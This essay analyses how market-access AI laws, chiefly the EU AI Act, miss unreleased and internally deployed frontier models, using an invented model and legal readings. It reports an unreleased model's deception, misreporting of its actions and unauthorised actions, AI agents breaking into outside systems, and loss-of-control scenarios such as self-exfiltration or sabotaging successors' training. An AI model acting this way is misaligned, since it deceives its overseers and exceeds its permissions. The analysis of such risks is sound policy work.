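# Market-access regulation and the risks of unreleased and internally deployed frontier AI models

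## What market-access rules are and when they begin to apply

A market-access rule is a legal duty that a firm must meet in order to sell, supply or use a product in a given territory. Most product-safety law takes this form. A firm that wants to sell kettles in the European Union, for example, must make them safe, or the authorities can keep them out of the shops or fine the firm. Governments now apply the same approach to artificial intelligence, including frontier models, which are the models at or near the highest general capability at the time. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the main example. American and Chinese companies develop nearly all frontier models, so almost every other government that wants to regulate the developers has to regulate foreign companies, and its most obvious source of leverage is their wish to sell to its customers.

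A developer can have a working model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can use it. During that time it may use the model for its own projects, and it may decide never to sell it. Whether product rules can address dangers that arise in that period depends a good deal on when the rules start to apply.

### How product-safety law works

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the General Product Safety Regulation, is a simple example of a market-access rule. It covers consumer goods, and its central requirement is that firms put only safe products on the market. Before putting a product on the market, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and write technical documentation, which it must keep for ten years and show to the authorities on request. If the manufacturer later has reason to think the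 product is dangerous, it must warn consumers and the authorities, and it must fix the fault, withdraw the product from the market or recall units already sold.

The phrase "placing on the market" determines when market-access rules begin to apply. In EU law, it means making a product available on the Union market for the first time. "Making available" covers any supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays, so a free trial counts.

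Foreign manufacturers face the same requirements as European ones, according to the European Commission's 2022 *Blue Guide*, its handbook on EU product rules. The guide also treats an online offer as an offer in the EU if the seller directs its business there. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, no product may go on sale unless a firm in the EU takes responsibility for it, so regulators have someone to contact within the EU and do not need to send inspectors abroad.

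The same handbook also explains what falls outside the rules. The Commission calls placing on the market "the most decisive point in time" for these laws. A product is placed on the market only if it is finished and there is an offer or agreement to transfer it, or some right over it, to somebody else. A machine that a firm builds for its own use normally does not qualify. Pre-production units sent out for testing and stock that the manufacturer has not yet supplied to anyone do not qualify either. The rules also do not stop a firm from making goods to another country's requirements, so long as it keeps them off the EU market.

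The law firm Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) describes the exclusion for own use as long-standing guidance, but legislators have sometimes removed it. EU laws on machinery and measuring instruments cover equipment that a manufacturer makes for itself. Other EU laws, such as the one on lifts, also cover "putting into service", meaning first use.

The exclusions make sense for kettles. A faulty kettle on a factory test bench might scald the tester, which workplace law covers, but it will not hurt customers. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that AI rules have inherited this approach from product law: they assume that development comes before deployment and that risk comes from use outside the company, and they impose duties starting at market entry.

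A non-leading state, meaning one that does not host the developers of the most capable models, has practical reasons to accept these limits. It cannot search an office in San Francisco or compel the engineers there to testify, but it can decide what its own residents may buy. The alternatives are slow or partial. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, treats dependence on American and Chinese technology as unavoidable and recommends ways to gain some control within it, such as specialising in one part of the supply chain or sharing sovereignty with other countries. South Korea wants to build its own frontier model, in a programme that would start in March 2027, according to Reuters' *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. Even if the programme fully succeeds, it will give South Korea no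 authority over models built by foreign companies.

### The life of one model

Suppose a developer in California trains a model called M and plans to sell it worldwide. The dates and quantities that follow are invented.

M's development begins with pre-training, a long stage in which the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, by having it predict huge amounts of text and other data. Regulators measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. M's pre-training takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 120 days, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ a day. Under a "pure" market-access rule, all duties begin when a model is supplied in the territory.

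| Date in 2027 | What happens | Days before EU release | Does a pure EU market-access rule apply to M? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Pre-training begins | 315 | No |
| 15 March | First usable checkpoint | 245 | No |
| 1 June | Staff start using M for everyday coding | 167 | No |
| 21 June | M starts work on AI research, including its own successor | 147 | No |
| 1 August | Formal testing before release | 106 | No |
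| 6 September | Limited release to 40 American companies | 70 | No |
| 15 November | General release in the EU | 0 | **Yes, for the first time** |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from partway through training. By 15 March, M has had 70 days of training, and any engineer with the checkpoint file and enough chips can run it. By late June, M is writing experiments, launching them and reading the results. It does this for nearly five months before the rule applies.

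Small changes to these facts can change the date on which the rule begins to apply. If one of the forty companies in September is German and uses M in Germany, the rule applies on 6 September, even if the preview is free. Sending M to an outside testing firm in August probably doesn't change the date under the handbook's treatment of pre-production units, though the analogy is loose. The handbook treats each kettle as entering the market separately, but M has no separate units. Its customers send requests over the internet to copies that stay in a data centre, and the developer may alter those copies every week.

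A pure rule can still have some influence before November. The developer must finish its risk analysis before the launch, so if it plans to sell in Europe, it has a reason to test properly in August and keep records. But this influence lasts only as long as the developer wants to sell there. If it drops the European launch in October, the rule imposes no duty for anything it did with M in June.

The AI Act is only partly a rule of this kind. Its heaviest model duties concern general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into many systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) summarises draft Commission guidance under which these duties apply from the start of pre-training. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of reasonably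 foreseeing that it will. M passes this threshold on 8 January, its fifth day of training, and a developer that had budgeted for thirty times as much compute would have foreseen this well before then.

Yet the European Commission also writes, on its question-and-answer page about the Act, that research, development and prototyping before a release on the market fall outside the law. One can reconcile the two statements for a model that is eventually sold in the EU by reading them to mean that the sale triggers the Act and the duties then also cover the period before the sale. They are much harder to reconcile for a model whose developer has not decided whether to sell it in the EU, or has decided not to.

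### Internal deployment and loss of control

Internal deployment means a developer uses its own model for real work, whether or not it ever releases the model. Kwon and Casper distinguish this from development because the system already functions and produces value, though only inside the company. M's internal deployment starts on 1 June, or as early as March if an engineer begins to rely on the checkpoint then.

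The model that staff use in June may also differ from the one that customers get in November. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request because they haven't been trained to refuse harmful ones. Such a system may have permission to change experimental code, start training runs or call on other AI systems, while a customer's chatbot has no such access to the developer's servers. So M could have fewer safeguards and wider permissions in June, when no product rule yet covers it, than in November, when one does.

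Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. A model might copy its weights to outside computers and keep running there, or tamper with its successor's training without staff noticing. The Commission lists models that "escape human control" as an example of systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

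That definition does not require a sale. Many familiar AI harms do require some contact with the public. For example, a biased hiring tool harms nobody until an employer uses it on applicants. Loss of control requires a model that is sufficiently capable and that is running somewhere with access to something that matters. Its likelihood at each stage is an empirical question, but M meets the second condition from June at the latest.

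Three situations are easy to run together here, and a market-access rule works differently in each.

- **A model not yet released.** This is M in June. The developer wants European revenue in November, so European authorities have a prospective hold over it, though no pure market-access duty has begun.
- **A model never released.** Suppose the developer finds M more valuable as a research tool than as a product and cancels both launches. A pure market-access rule then never applies to M, in any country, however long the company uses it. The developer may later sell models that M helped to build, and the rule will apply to those.
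- **A model released only elsewhere.** The developer sells M in the United States and stays out of Europe. M is no longer an unreleased model, and outsiders can examine it and publish what they find, but a pure EU rule still has no starting date.

The Commission's draft guidance partly closes the gap for a model sold only outside the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, M counts as placed on the EU market when another firm builds it into a system and sells that system in the EU. The Californian developer then has the provider's duties, unless it has explicitly excluded use in the EU. If it has, the duties pass to the firm that built the system, which did not train M and may know little about how M behaved during training.

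### What triggers the rules in different countries

The EU and South Korea have binding duties for frontier models. Japan and the United Kingdom have no comparable duties, and Australia has announced that it will legislate.

| Jurisdiction | Main trigger | Binding frontier duties in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Placing a model on the EU market | Yes, since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
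| South Korea | Effect on users or markets in Korea, plus three tests for the frontier duties | Yes, since January 2026; fines mostly on hold |
| Japan | None specific to frontier models | No |
| United Kingdom | None specific to frontier models | No |
| Australia | Doing business in Australia (planned) | Not yet |

EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk. Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, has been able to demand information, order recalls and impose fines. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until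 August 2027 to comply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) called Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for frontier systems. This is correct only if the EU is excluded, since its duties began to apply in August 2025.

The Korean threshold is also harder to meet. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026), a ZDNet Korea news report, lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet: at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, state-of-the-art technology, and a prospect of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. M would meet the compute condition on 13 February, five weeks after it passed the European threshold, but someone would still have to judge whether it met the other two. Operators of qualifying systems must find, assess and reduce risks during both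 development and operation, monitor for accidents, and send the results to the science minister.

As written, South Korea's AI Basic Act can apply without a sale, because it covers systems abroad if they affect users or markets in Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). But its duties fall on "AI business operators", and it is unsettled who counts as one. *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports a warning from the lawyer Kang Ji-won about the word "provide" in the Act's definition. A bank that screens loan applicants with its own AI could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act. Kang asked for a clearer text and did not claim that in-house AI is exempt. The example concerns banks, but a developer using M for its own research could try the same argument.

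The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, US government guidance for exporters, advises firms to make sure they comply before entering the Korean market. It also notes that the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life. Large foreign firms without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative, for example if they average a million daily users in Korea. EU law similarly requires a responsible firm inside the Union.

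The fines are small. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) puts the maximum at 30 million won for high-impact AI, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as loan screening, and only a business that ignores a corrective order can be fined. That is about $20,000 at the exchange rate in the American guidance, a negligible amount for a frontier developer. An order to suspend a service would matter far more.

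Under Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate and give advice. As passed, the act has no fines and no special duties for frontier models. The British government promised in 2024 to introduce legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models, but no such law was in force by autumn 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release, by agreement with the companies.

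Australia announced its plans in November 2026, after OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had broken into a government website. As 김 reports, the planned law would require independent evaluation and incident reporting, and would create a dedicated regulator. The government has not yet settled the detailed criteria or the timetable. It intends to impose the duties on frontier companies that want to do business in the country. If the final law keeps that trigger and the duties cover everything a company develops, a developer that sells one old model in Australia could have to give the government information about a new, unreleased one.

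## The argument that rules on products miss internally used models

Unlike the law that Australia plans, a pure market-access rule attaches its duties to a particular model, once somebody supplies it. Critics say that rules of this kind leave out the months, and occasionally the whole life, in which a developer uses a model only for its own work. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers use models for serious work before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them.
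2. That use can lead to a loss of control.
3. The resulting harm can reach people in states that do not host the developer.
4. A market-access rule imposes duties on a model only once the developer supplies it, or puts it to use, in the state's territory.
5. Exclusion from the market, the penalty on which such a rule finally rests, does not change what the developer does with the model at home.

If all five are true, the rule does not protect people in a non-leading state from a loss of control that begins inside a foreign company.

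A product rule can have some effect before release if the developer plans to sell in the territory, as the developer of the invented model M did, so this argument is easy to overstate. A more defensible version is that some of the risk doesn't depend on a sale, and a product rule cannot reduce that part however strict it is or however well the state enforces it. This matters even if internal use is not the main danger, as long as the risk from it is big enough for a government to care about.

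Kwon and Casper strengthen the argument with two points. First, internal use shapes later products. When a company uses its best model to speed up AI research, that work determines what it will sell next and how soon. Second, developers respond to rules. If oversight concentrates on release, they may keep their most capable systems inside the company, and a stricter product rule would then push more of the risk beyond what it covers. Kwon and Casper present this as a possibility and do not identify a developer that has done it.

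### Five separate failures

The argument covers five different failures, and a legislature would have to do something different about each.

| Failure | How it affects M | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| No triggering event | The developer cancels every launch and keeps M for research | Start the duties at training or internal use |
| No territorial link | M runs in California for staff in California | Attach the duties to any company that sells anything in the state |
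| Duties that come too late | M does AI research for 147 days before its EU release | Start the duties earlier |
| No outside signal | In June, nobody outside the company knows what M can do | Require reports on unreleased models, and check them |
| A remedy that leaves the model running | The EU bars M, and staff in California carry on using it | Authority over the company, its staff or its computers |

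Rules triggered by a sale in the EU apply late to a model that the developer eventually sells there, and never apply if the developer doesn't sell it there. A law can fix the lateness by reaching back to the start of training once a sale happens, but this does nothing about a model that never goes on sale.

Territory is a separate problem. Suppose a state amends its law so that internal use counts as use. M still runs in California for Californian staff, so a rule about use within the state's own territory does not cover it. If engineers in a Dublin office log in to M, Ireland has a link to it, but the developer can end that link by closing their accounts.

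Better drafting could fix much of this. A state could require every company that sells any AI product to its residents to report on each of its large models, wherever the model runs. The developer might refuse or send a misleading report, but it would have a duty to report. Drafting would help much less with the remedy. A state can do little more than shut out a foreign developer that has no staff or assets in its territory, and the developer would still have M afterwards.

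### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper compared four legal frameworks as they stood in January 2026: the EU AI Act together with its Code of Practice (a voluntary code that providers can use to show compliance), California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. New York has since amended its law. They examined whether each text covers internal use, whether its assessments can keep up with a changing system, and what a regulator can find out. A close reading of legal texts can show that a gap exists on paper, but not that any company has used it.

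They call the first gap scope ambiguity. The Senate bill is the clearest case, because it defines a developer broadly but defines deployment as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody. A company that trains a very large model purely for its own research would arguably have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But the bill enforces this by prohibiting deployment, so a company that refused and never released the model would face no consequence. The California and New York laws do mention internal use, requiring large developers to review their risk assessments before they deploy a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so it is unclear whether a model that forty engineers consult every day would qualify.

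The next gap is that assessments happen at particular moments while internal systems keep changing. Developers retrain them on company data, connect them to new tools and split them into variants for different jobs. Under the Code of Practice, a provider must reassess a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case, but the provider makes that judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that M's developer treats any gain of less than 5% on its capability tests as immaterial and compares each version only with the previous one. If M improves by 2% a week, no weekly update triggers a reassessment. After the 21 weeks between June and the EU release, M scores 52% higher than the version the developer assessed.

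The last of the three gaps is unequal information. To establish that a company falls under the law, a regulator needs to know how much computation its models used, what they can do and how staff use them, but it usually cannot demand those facts until it has established that the law applies. Officials in New York can learn from its registration scheme which developers exist, but not which systems they run internally. California receives confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, without the underlying test data or any independent check. In the EU, a company must file a detailed report on a model only if it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the regulator would mostly have a general description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government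 inspectors work on site.

Three of these four frameworks are American, so the gaps appear even where legislators have the developers within their own borders. A regulator in Brussels or Canberra has the same problems, plus those of territory and remedy. Distance also weakens some proposed fixes. Kwon and Casper suggest, for example, that duties could begin once a model's internal use passes a set amount of computation, which they consider easier to verify than a judgement about how important the work is. A foreign regulator would lose much of that advantage, since the developer would be supplying the measurements from a data centre in California.

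However, the California law shows that legislators can choose whether to regulate internal use, and two American states have explicitly done so.

### What a complete sales ban would remove

A rough calculation helps to separate the part of the risk that a state can exclude from the part that it cannot. Let H be the harm that a non-leading state expects from frontier models in a year. It has three parts, according to where the copy that starts the trouble is running:

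H = H(release at home) + H(release elsewhere) + H(internal use abroad)

A perfectly enforced sales ban removes only the harm from release at home. In the table, whose figures are all invented, a loss-of-control incident would cost the state €20 billion. The yearly probability of one is 0.025% from copies in use at home, 0.075% from copies released elsewhere and 0.1% from internal use abroad. Multiplying each probability by the cost gives the loss-of-control column. The ordinary-harm column covers things like fraud, cyberattacks by customers and bad medical advice.

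| Where the harm starts | Ordinary harm (€m a year) | Loss of control (€m a year) | Total (€m a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release at home | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Release elsewhere | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Internal use abroad | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| **All** | **60** | **40** | **100** |

The ban removes half of the total harm and three quarters of the ordinary harm, but only €5 million (12.5%) of the €40 million in harm from loss of control.

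That percentage depends on the made-up probabilities. If internal use is ten times as dangerous, the ban removes about 2% of the loss-of-control harm (5 out of 220). If internal use carries no danger, the ban still removes only a quarter (5 out of 20), because copies released in other countries remain. So a good part of the ban's weakness would persist even if every developer released its models on the day it finished them, because a loss of control can start in one country and do damage in another.

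A ban could also change the other two parts. If the developer moved the computers that used to serve the state's customers over to internal research, and this raised the internal probability from 0.1% to 0.125%, the extra €5 million would cancel the whole loss-of-control gain. This is speculative. It is at least as plausible that the developer would accept safety conditions in order to keep selling, and that these would reduce the risk from both released copies and internal use. If they cut the loss-of-control risk from released copies by 40% and from internal use by 10%, the state would avoid €10 million of harm, twice what the ban achieves. The calculation is therefore a stronger argument against bans than against conditions that a developer is willing to meet.

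### GPT-6.1 Astra

The closest real case to M with a cancelled launch is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI designed to handle complex work with less human help. OpenAI planned to release it in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back.

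Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. It also reports that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for a model slacking off when a task gets hard, and then had to weigh the resulting persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's decision kept the model out of every market at once, which no single state could order, but the company still had the model. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, OpenAI may use the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for further training, which could produce new models. The report gives no details of what OpenAI has done with it. Seven weeks later, the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping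 Prior Release* (2026) covers both the scrapped release and the successor but doesn't link the new model to the old base, so it would be a guess to say that GPT-6.2 Astra was built from the shelved model.

The case fits the argument well on the remedy. It also fits on the missing trigger, at least for a pure market-access rule, because OpenAI did not supply GPT-6.1 Astra to any customers. It fits less well on the missing signal, because the Wall Street Journal made the story public, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, discussed the results with the newspaper. The public still learned few details. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and that the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify them.

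Information about the earlier GPT-6 Astra had also come out before its release. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reported on 1 September that OpenAI had announced the model was significantly more capable than anything the company offered the public and needed extra safety layers during development. So information about unreleased models does get out, but in both cases much of it came from the company.

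The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe tests rather than everyday work by staff, so it is a clear case of an unreleased model but not of internal deployment. GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence of internal deployment. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that before OpenAI widened the model's internal use in Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models and can stop them. These sound like sensible precautions, and OpenAI chose them itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, has a section on internal deployment, but the company published it only on 17 November, the day of the release.

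In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's statement that this is OpenAI's "first externally released model to meet the High threshold for AI Self-Improvement". The threshold concerns a model's ability to help improve AI systems. The word "externally" leaves open whether an unreleased model had already met it.

One detail of the GPT-6.1 case supports both sides. Jain told reporters that OpenAI holds models to a particularly high standard when it releases them to users. This suggests a lower standard for models used only internally, although Jain did not say so. It also suggests that the prospect of release helps make companies test carefully. OpenAI found the deception in a model that it meant to sell within weeks, and it might have examined the model less closely if it had never planned to sell it.

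### How well the premises hold up

The premise about internal use has the best support. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that before 2026 AI had already generated about 90% of the company's internal code. There is much less evidence that developers use models they never release. GPT-6.1 Astra is the obvious candidate, but its successor was on sale within two months. Developers have strong reasons to sell what they build. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes OpenAI's release schedule as "breakneck", with GPT-6 Astra and two further GPT-6 models all arriving in September. For now, duties that apply too late are probably a bigger practical problem than models that never trigger them.

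The premise that internal use can lead to a loss of control is plausible, but it rests mainly on reasoning about how things could go wrong. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer that unknowingly uses a scheming model to automate its AI research or even to replace its safety researchers. A scheming model hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate, and in this role it could influence the training of later models. The paper describes how this could happen but does not estimate how likely it is, and the argument holds only if the probability is more than negligible.

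Harm can cross borders, as when an experimental OpenAI model got into an Australian health database. Not every internal failure would harm other countries. A model that ruins an experiment mostly costs its developer money. Harm is most likely to cross borders in the worst cases, such as a model that copies itself onto computers abroad. Countries that don't lead in AI also get less in exchange for the risk. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, in a June 2026 interview that Tom Reed wrote up, argues that by default most countries outside the United States and China would take on all the risk and receive almost none of the benefit.

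The argument assumes that duties begin only with supply or use in the territory. This is true of a pure market-access rule by definition, but it is disputed for actual laws. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls the EU Act's coverage of internal deployment "an open question", and Kwon and Casper think the Act can be read to include most of it. If they are right, the argument is somewhat weaker against the EU's law, though territorial limits would still make it hard to apply that law to a model that runs only in California.

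The premise about exclusion is the weakest because it accounts only for the penalty's effect after a government imposes it. Barring a company from a market does not switch off its models, but most penalties work as threats. Nearly every frontier developer has other products to sell, and a state could make those sales depend on how the company handles M. Kwon and Casper include a version of this among their enforcement options, in which a developer's external releases are restricted until it demonstrates that its internal use complies. Whether any non-leading market is valuable enough for such a threat to work depends on economic and political facts that the five premises do not cover.

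Two things limit a state's power to influence internal use by threatening to close its market. First, the developer's home government can remove the threat. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A foreign state cannot use access to its customers as leverage over a model if the developer's own government forbids the developer to serve them. Second, the threat influences only conduct that the state might discover. A developer that wanted to keep its European sales could still break a rule about internal use if it thought nobody in Europe would find out.

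## The argument that the EU AI Act already covers internal use

Some lawyers think the EU needs no new law for internally used models, because the AI Act already covers many of them. If they are right, the developer of M already has duties under the Act in June, when its staff are using M for AI research, and Europe's remaining problem is mainly enforcement. The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. She argues that companies cannot assume such models are outside the Act's scope.

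Unlike California's law, the Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name, so whether it covers internal use depends on how several definitions fit together. In the May 2026 version of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo examines these definitions in detail and argues that the Act plausibly covers most internal use of frontier models within the EU, with a narrow exception for scientific research. He still calls the question open, and he wrote before amendments to the Act took effect in July.

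### Binding and non-binding texts

The argument draws on texts of very different legal weight. The Act's articles are binding. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs at the front that explain the law's purpose, can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) rank lower still. The Commission acknowledges that they are not legally binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, though the Commission will base its own enforcement on them. The Code of Practice is voluntary. This ranking matters because the passages that best support covering internally used models are in the recitals, the guidelines and the Code.

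### What the articles cover

The Act distinguishes between a model, such as M, and an AI system, such as M connected to a coding tool with permission to edit files and start training runs. The provider of a frontier model must evaluate it and reduce its systemic risks. The Act's rules for systems concentrate on sensitive uses, which include hiring but not writing code for an AI company.

Article 2(1) sets out who falls under the Act:

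- Point (a) covers providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the Union market, or that put AI systems into service in the Union.
- Point (b) covers deployers in the Union. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority.
- Point (c) covers providers and deployers in other countries if somebody in the Union uses the output of their AI system.

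General-purpose models appear only in point (a), and only in connection with placing on the market. Like general product law, Articles 3(9) and 3(10) define this as a first supply for distribution or use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity.

Article 3(11) defines putting into service broadly enough to include supplying an AI system for the provider's "own use in the Union". EU machinery law similarly covers equipment that a manufacturer makes for its own use. But Article 3(11) applies to systems, and the Act has no equivalent for models.

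Other provisions narrow the Act's scope. Article 3(63) excludes models from the definition of general-purpose AI model while they are used for research, development or prototyping before being placed on the market. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service.

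An opponent of coverage can argue from these articles alone. M is a model, and the duties for models begin when a model is placed on the market. Nobody outside the company can use M in June, and it may not count as a general-purpose AI model while engineers use it only for research.

### Recital 97

Supporters of coverage rely heavily on Recital 97, which contains four relevant statements:

- If a provider integrates its own model into its own AI system, and makes that system available on the market or puts it into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
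- The model duties do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
- Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.
- The definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models that a developer uses, before placing them on the market, for the sole purpose of research, development and prototyping.

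The exemption for internal processes applies only if the model's use is not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and does not affect people's rights. A model that only tidies up the company's internal documentation would probably qualify. One that writes the training code for next year's product probably wouldn't, because the company needs that code to make the product. The developer could reply that its engineers would have written the code anyway, only more slowly, so the model was useful but not essential.

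The sentence about systemic risk is harder to interpret. On a broad reading, "always" overrides the exemption, so the developer of a systemic-risk model has duties even if its staff use the model only for filing. On a narrow reading, "relevant obligations" are those the articles already impose, which begin when a model is placed on the market. The narrow reading fits better with the rule that recitals cannot override articles. Under that reading, the sentence would still prevent the developer of a systemic-risk model that counts as placed on the market from using the exemption to escape its duties.

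### Pistillo's routes to coverage

The most natural argument for coverage relies on the words "own use". Suppose the developer has an office in Dublin and gives its engineers there access to M through a coding tool. Pistillo takes "supply" to mean making available, and if the developer built the tool for its staff, internal coding is its intended purpose. The definition of an AI system doesn't require an outside user. The main objection is that the Act doesn't explain "in the Union", and M runs in California even though the engineers using it are in Dublin. The Commission's *Blue Guide* supports coverage because it describes putting into service as the first use within the Union by the end user.

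On a bolder reading, internal use itself counts as placing a model on the market. Article 3(10) requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and an EU regulation on goods linked to deforestation defines the same phrase to include use in a trader's own business. The Commission's guidelines also list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. This reading would cover M directly rather than through the system around it. However, most people would not describe keeping a product as putting it on the market, and the *Blue Guide* requires an offer or agreement to transfer it to someone else. The reading would also erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, although the Act uses both terms. Pistillo concedes that this overlap may be reason enough not to pursue the reading.

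Under point (b), the Act could apply to internal use through the user of the system. The definition of a deployer does not restrict what a deployer uses the system for, so a Dublin subsidiary whose engineers use M's coding tool seems to qualify, wherever the developer built the tool. This may be the easiest argument to establish, but it achieves little because the subsidiary would come under the Act as a user of a system. The duty to reduce M's systemic risks would still depend on whether M itself is on the market.

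Under point (c), the Act could cover a system that runs entirely outside the EU. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer that automates AI research abroad and shares the results with its staff in the EU, who use them. Recital 12 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and research results fit fairly easily among these.

It is unclear how far the chain can extend. A Dublin engineer who acts on an experiment report that M wrote is using M's output. Few lawyers would say the same if she ran software that depends on a library M once improved, and the article sets no cut-off between the two cases.

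Most of these routes cover only systems, so Pistillo relies on Recital 97 to cover M itself. Frontier developers usually use general-purpose models internally, and a model is of little use for research until the developer connects it to tools, code and computers. Doing so integrates the developer's own model into its own AI system. If the developer then puts that system into service for its own staff, the model counts as placed on the market under the recital, and the model duties apply. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching the meaning of "placing on the market".

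This step relies on Recital 97 for something missing from Article 2(1)(a), which mentions putting into service for systems but not for models. Elsewhere, Pistillo himself gives recitals less weight than articles. He rejects Recital 109's exemption for anyone who develops *or* uses a model for scientific research because Article 2(6) is stricter. A developer could make the same objection to his use of Recital 97. He can answer that Recital 97 explains a term in the article without contradicting it. That distinction seems fair, but a court would have to agree.

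Pistillo also argues that the opposite reading has odd results. Some developers use narrower models internally, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. If the Act covers internal systems in general but excludes those built on general-purpose models, it would cover a company's own AlphaFold tool but not its most capable research agent. This is a good argument about what legislators should want, but it is weaker evidence of what they enacted. Pistillo notes that other commentators describe the duties for models as a light version of the duties for systems, and legislators who wanted light duties may also have accepted a narrower scope.

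### The research exclusions

Even if one of these routes works, a developer could argue that M is a research tool. Pistillo reads the scientific research exclusion in Article 2(6) narrowly, because of the words "specifically" and "sole". M meets neither requirement, because the developer intends to sell it and staff use it for everyday coding. It is harder to argue that the exclusion doesn't cover a model that the company trained only to do research.

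Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which falls under the Act once the resulting system is in service. The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and its definition of product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo derives two tests for AI research from these definitions, its scale and its purpose.

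By these tests, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour counts as scientific. So does a model that OpenAI trained with most of its weights at zero to make its internal workings easier to follow. Work on using a company's chips better counts as product-oriented.

The analogy with chemicals has limits, and Pistillo raises several. The Large Hadron Collider is huge but clearly scientific, so scale alone is a poor test of whether a project is scientific research. The EU's data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is also an unreliable test, because a general discovery about how models learn may end up in a product a year later.

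Article 2(6) may also contain a loophole. Its exclusion applies to systems *or* models, so a developer might build a special-purpose research system around a general-purpose model and claim the exclusion for the system. It is unclear how a court would treat the model inside the system.

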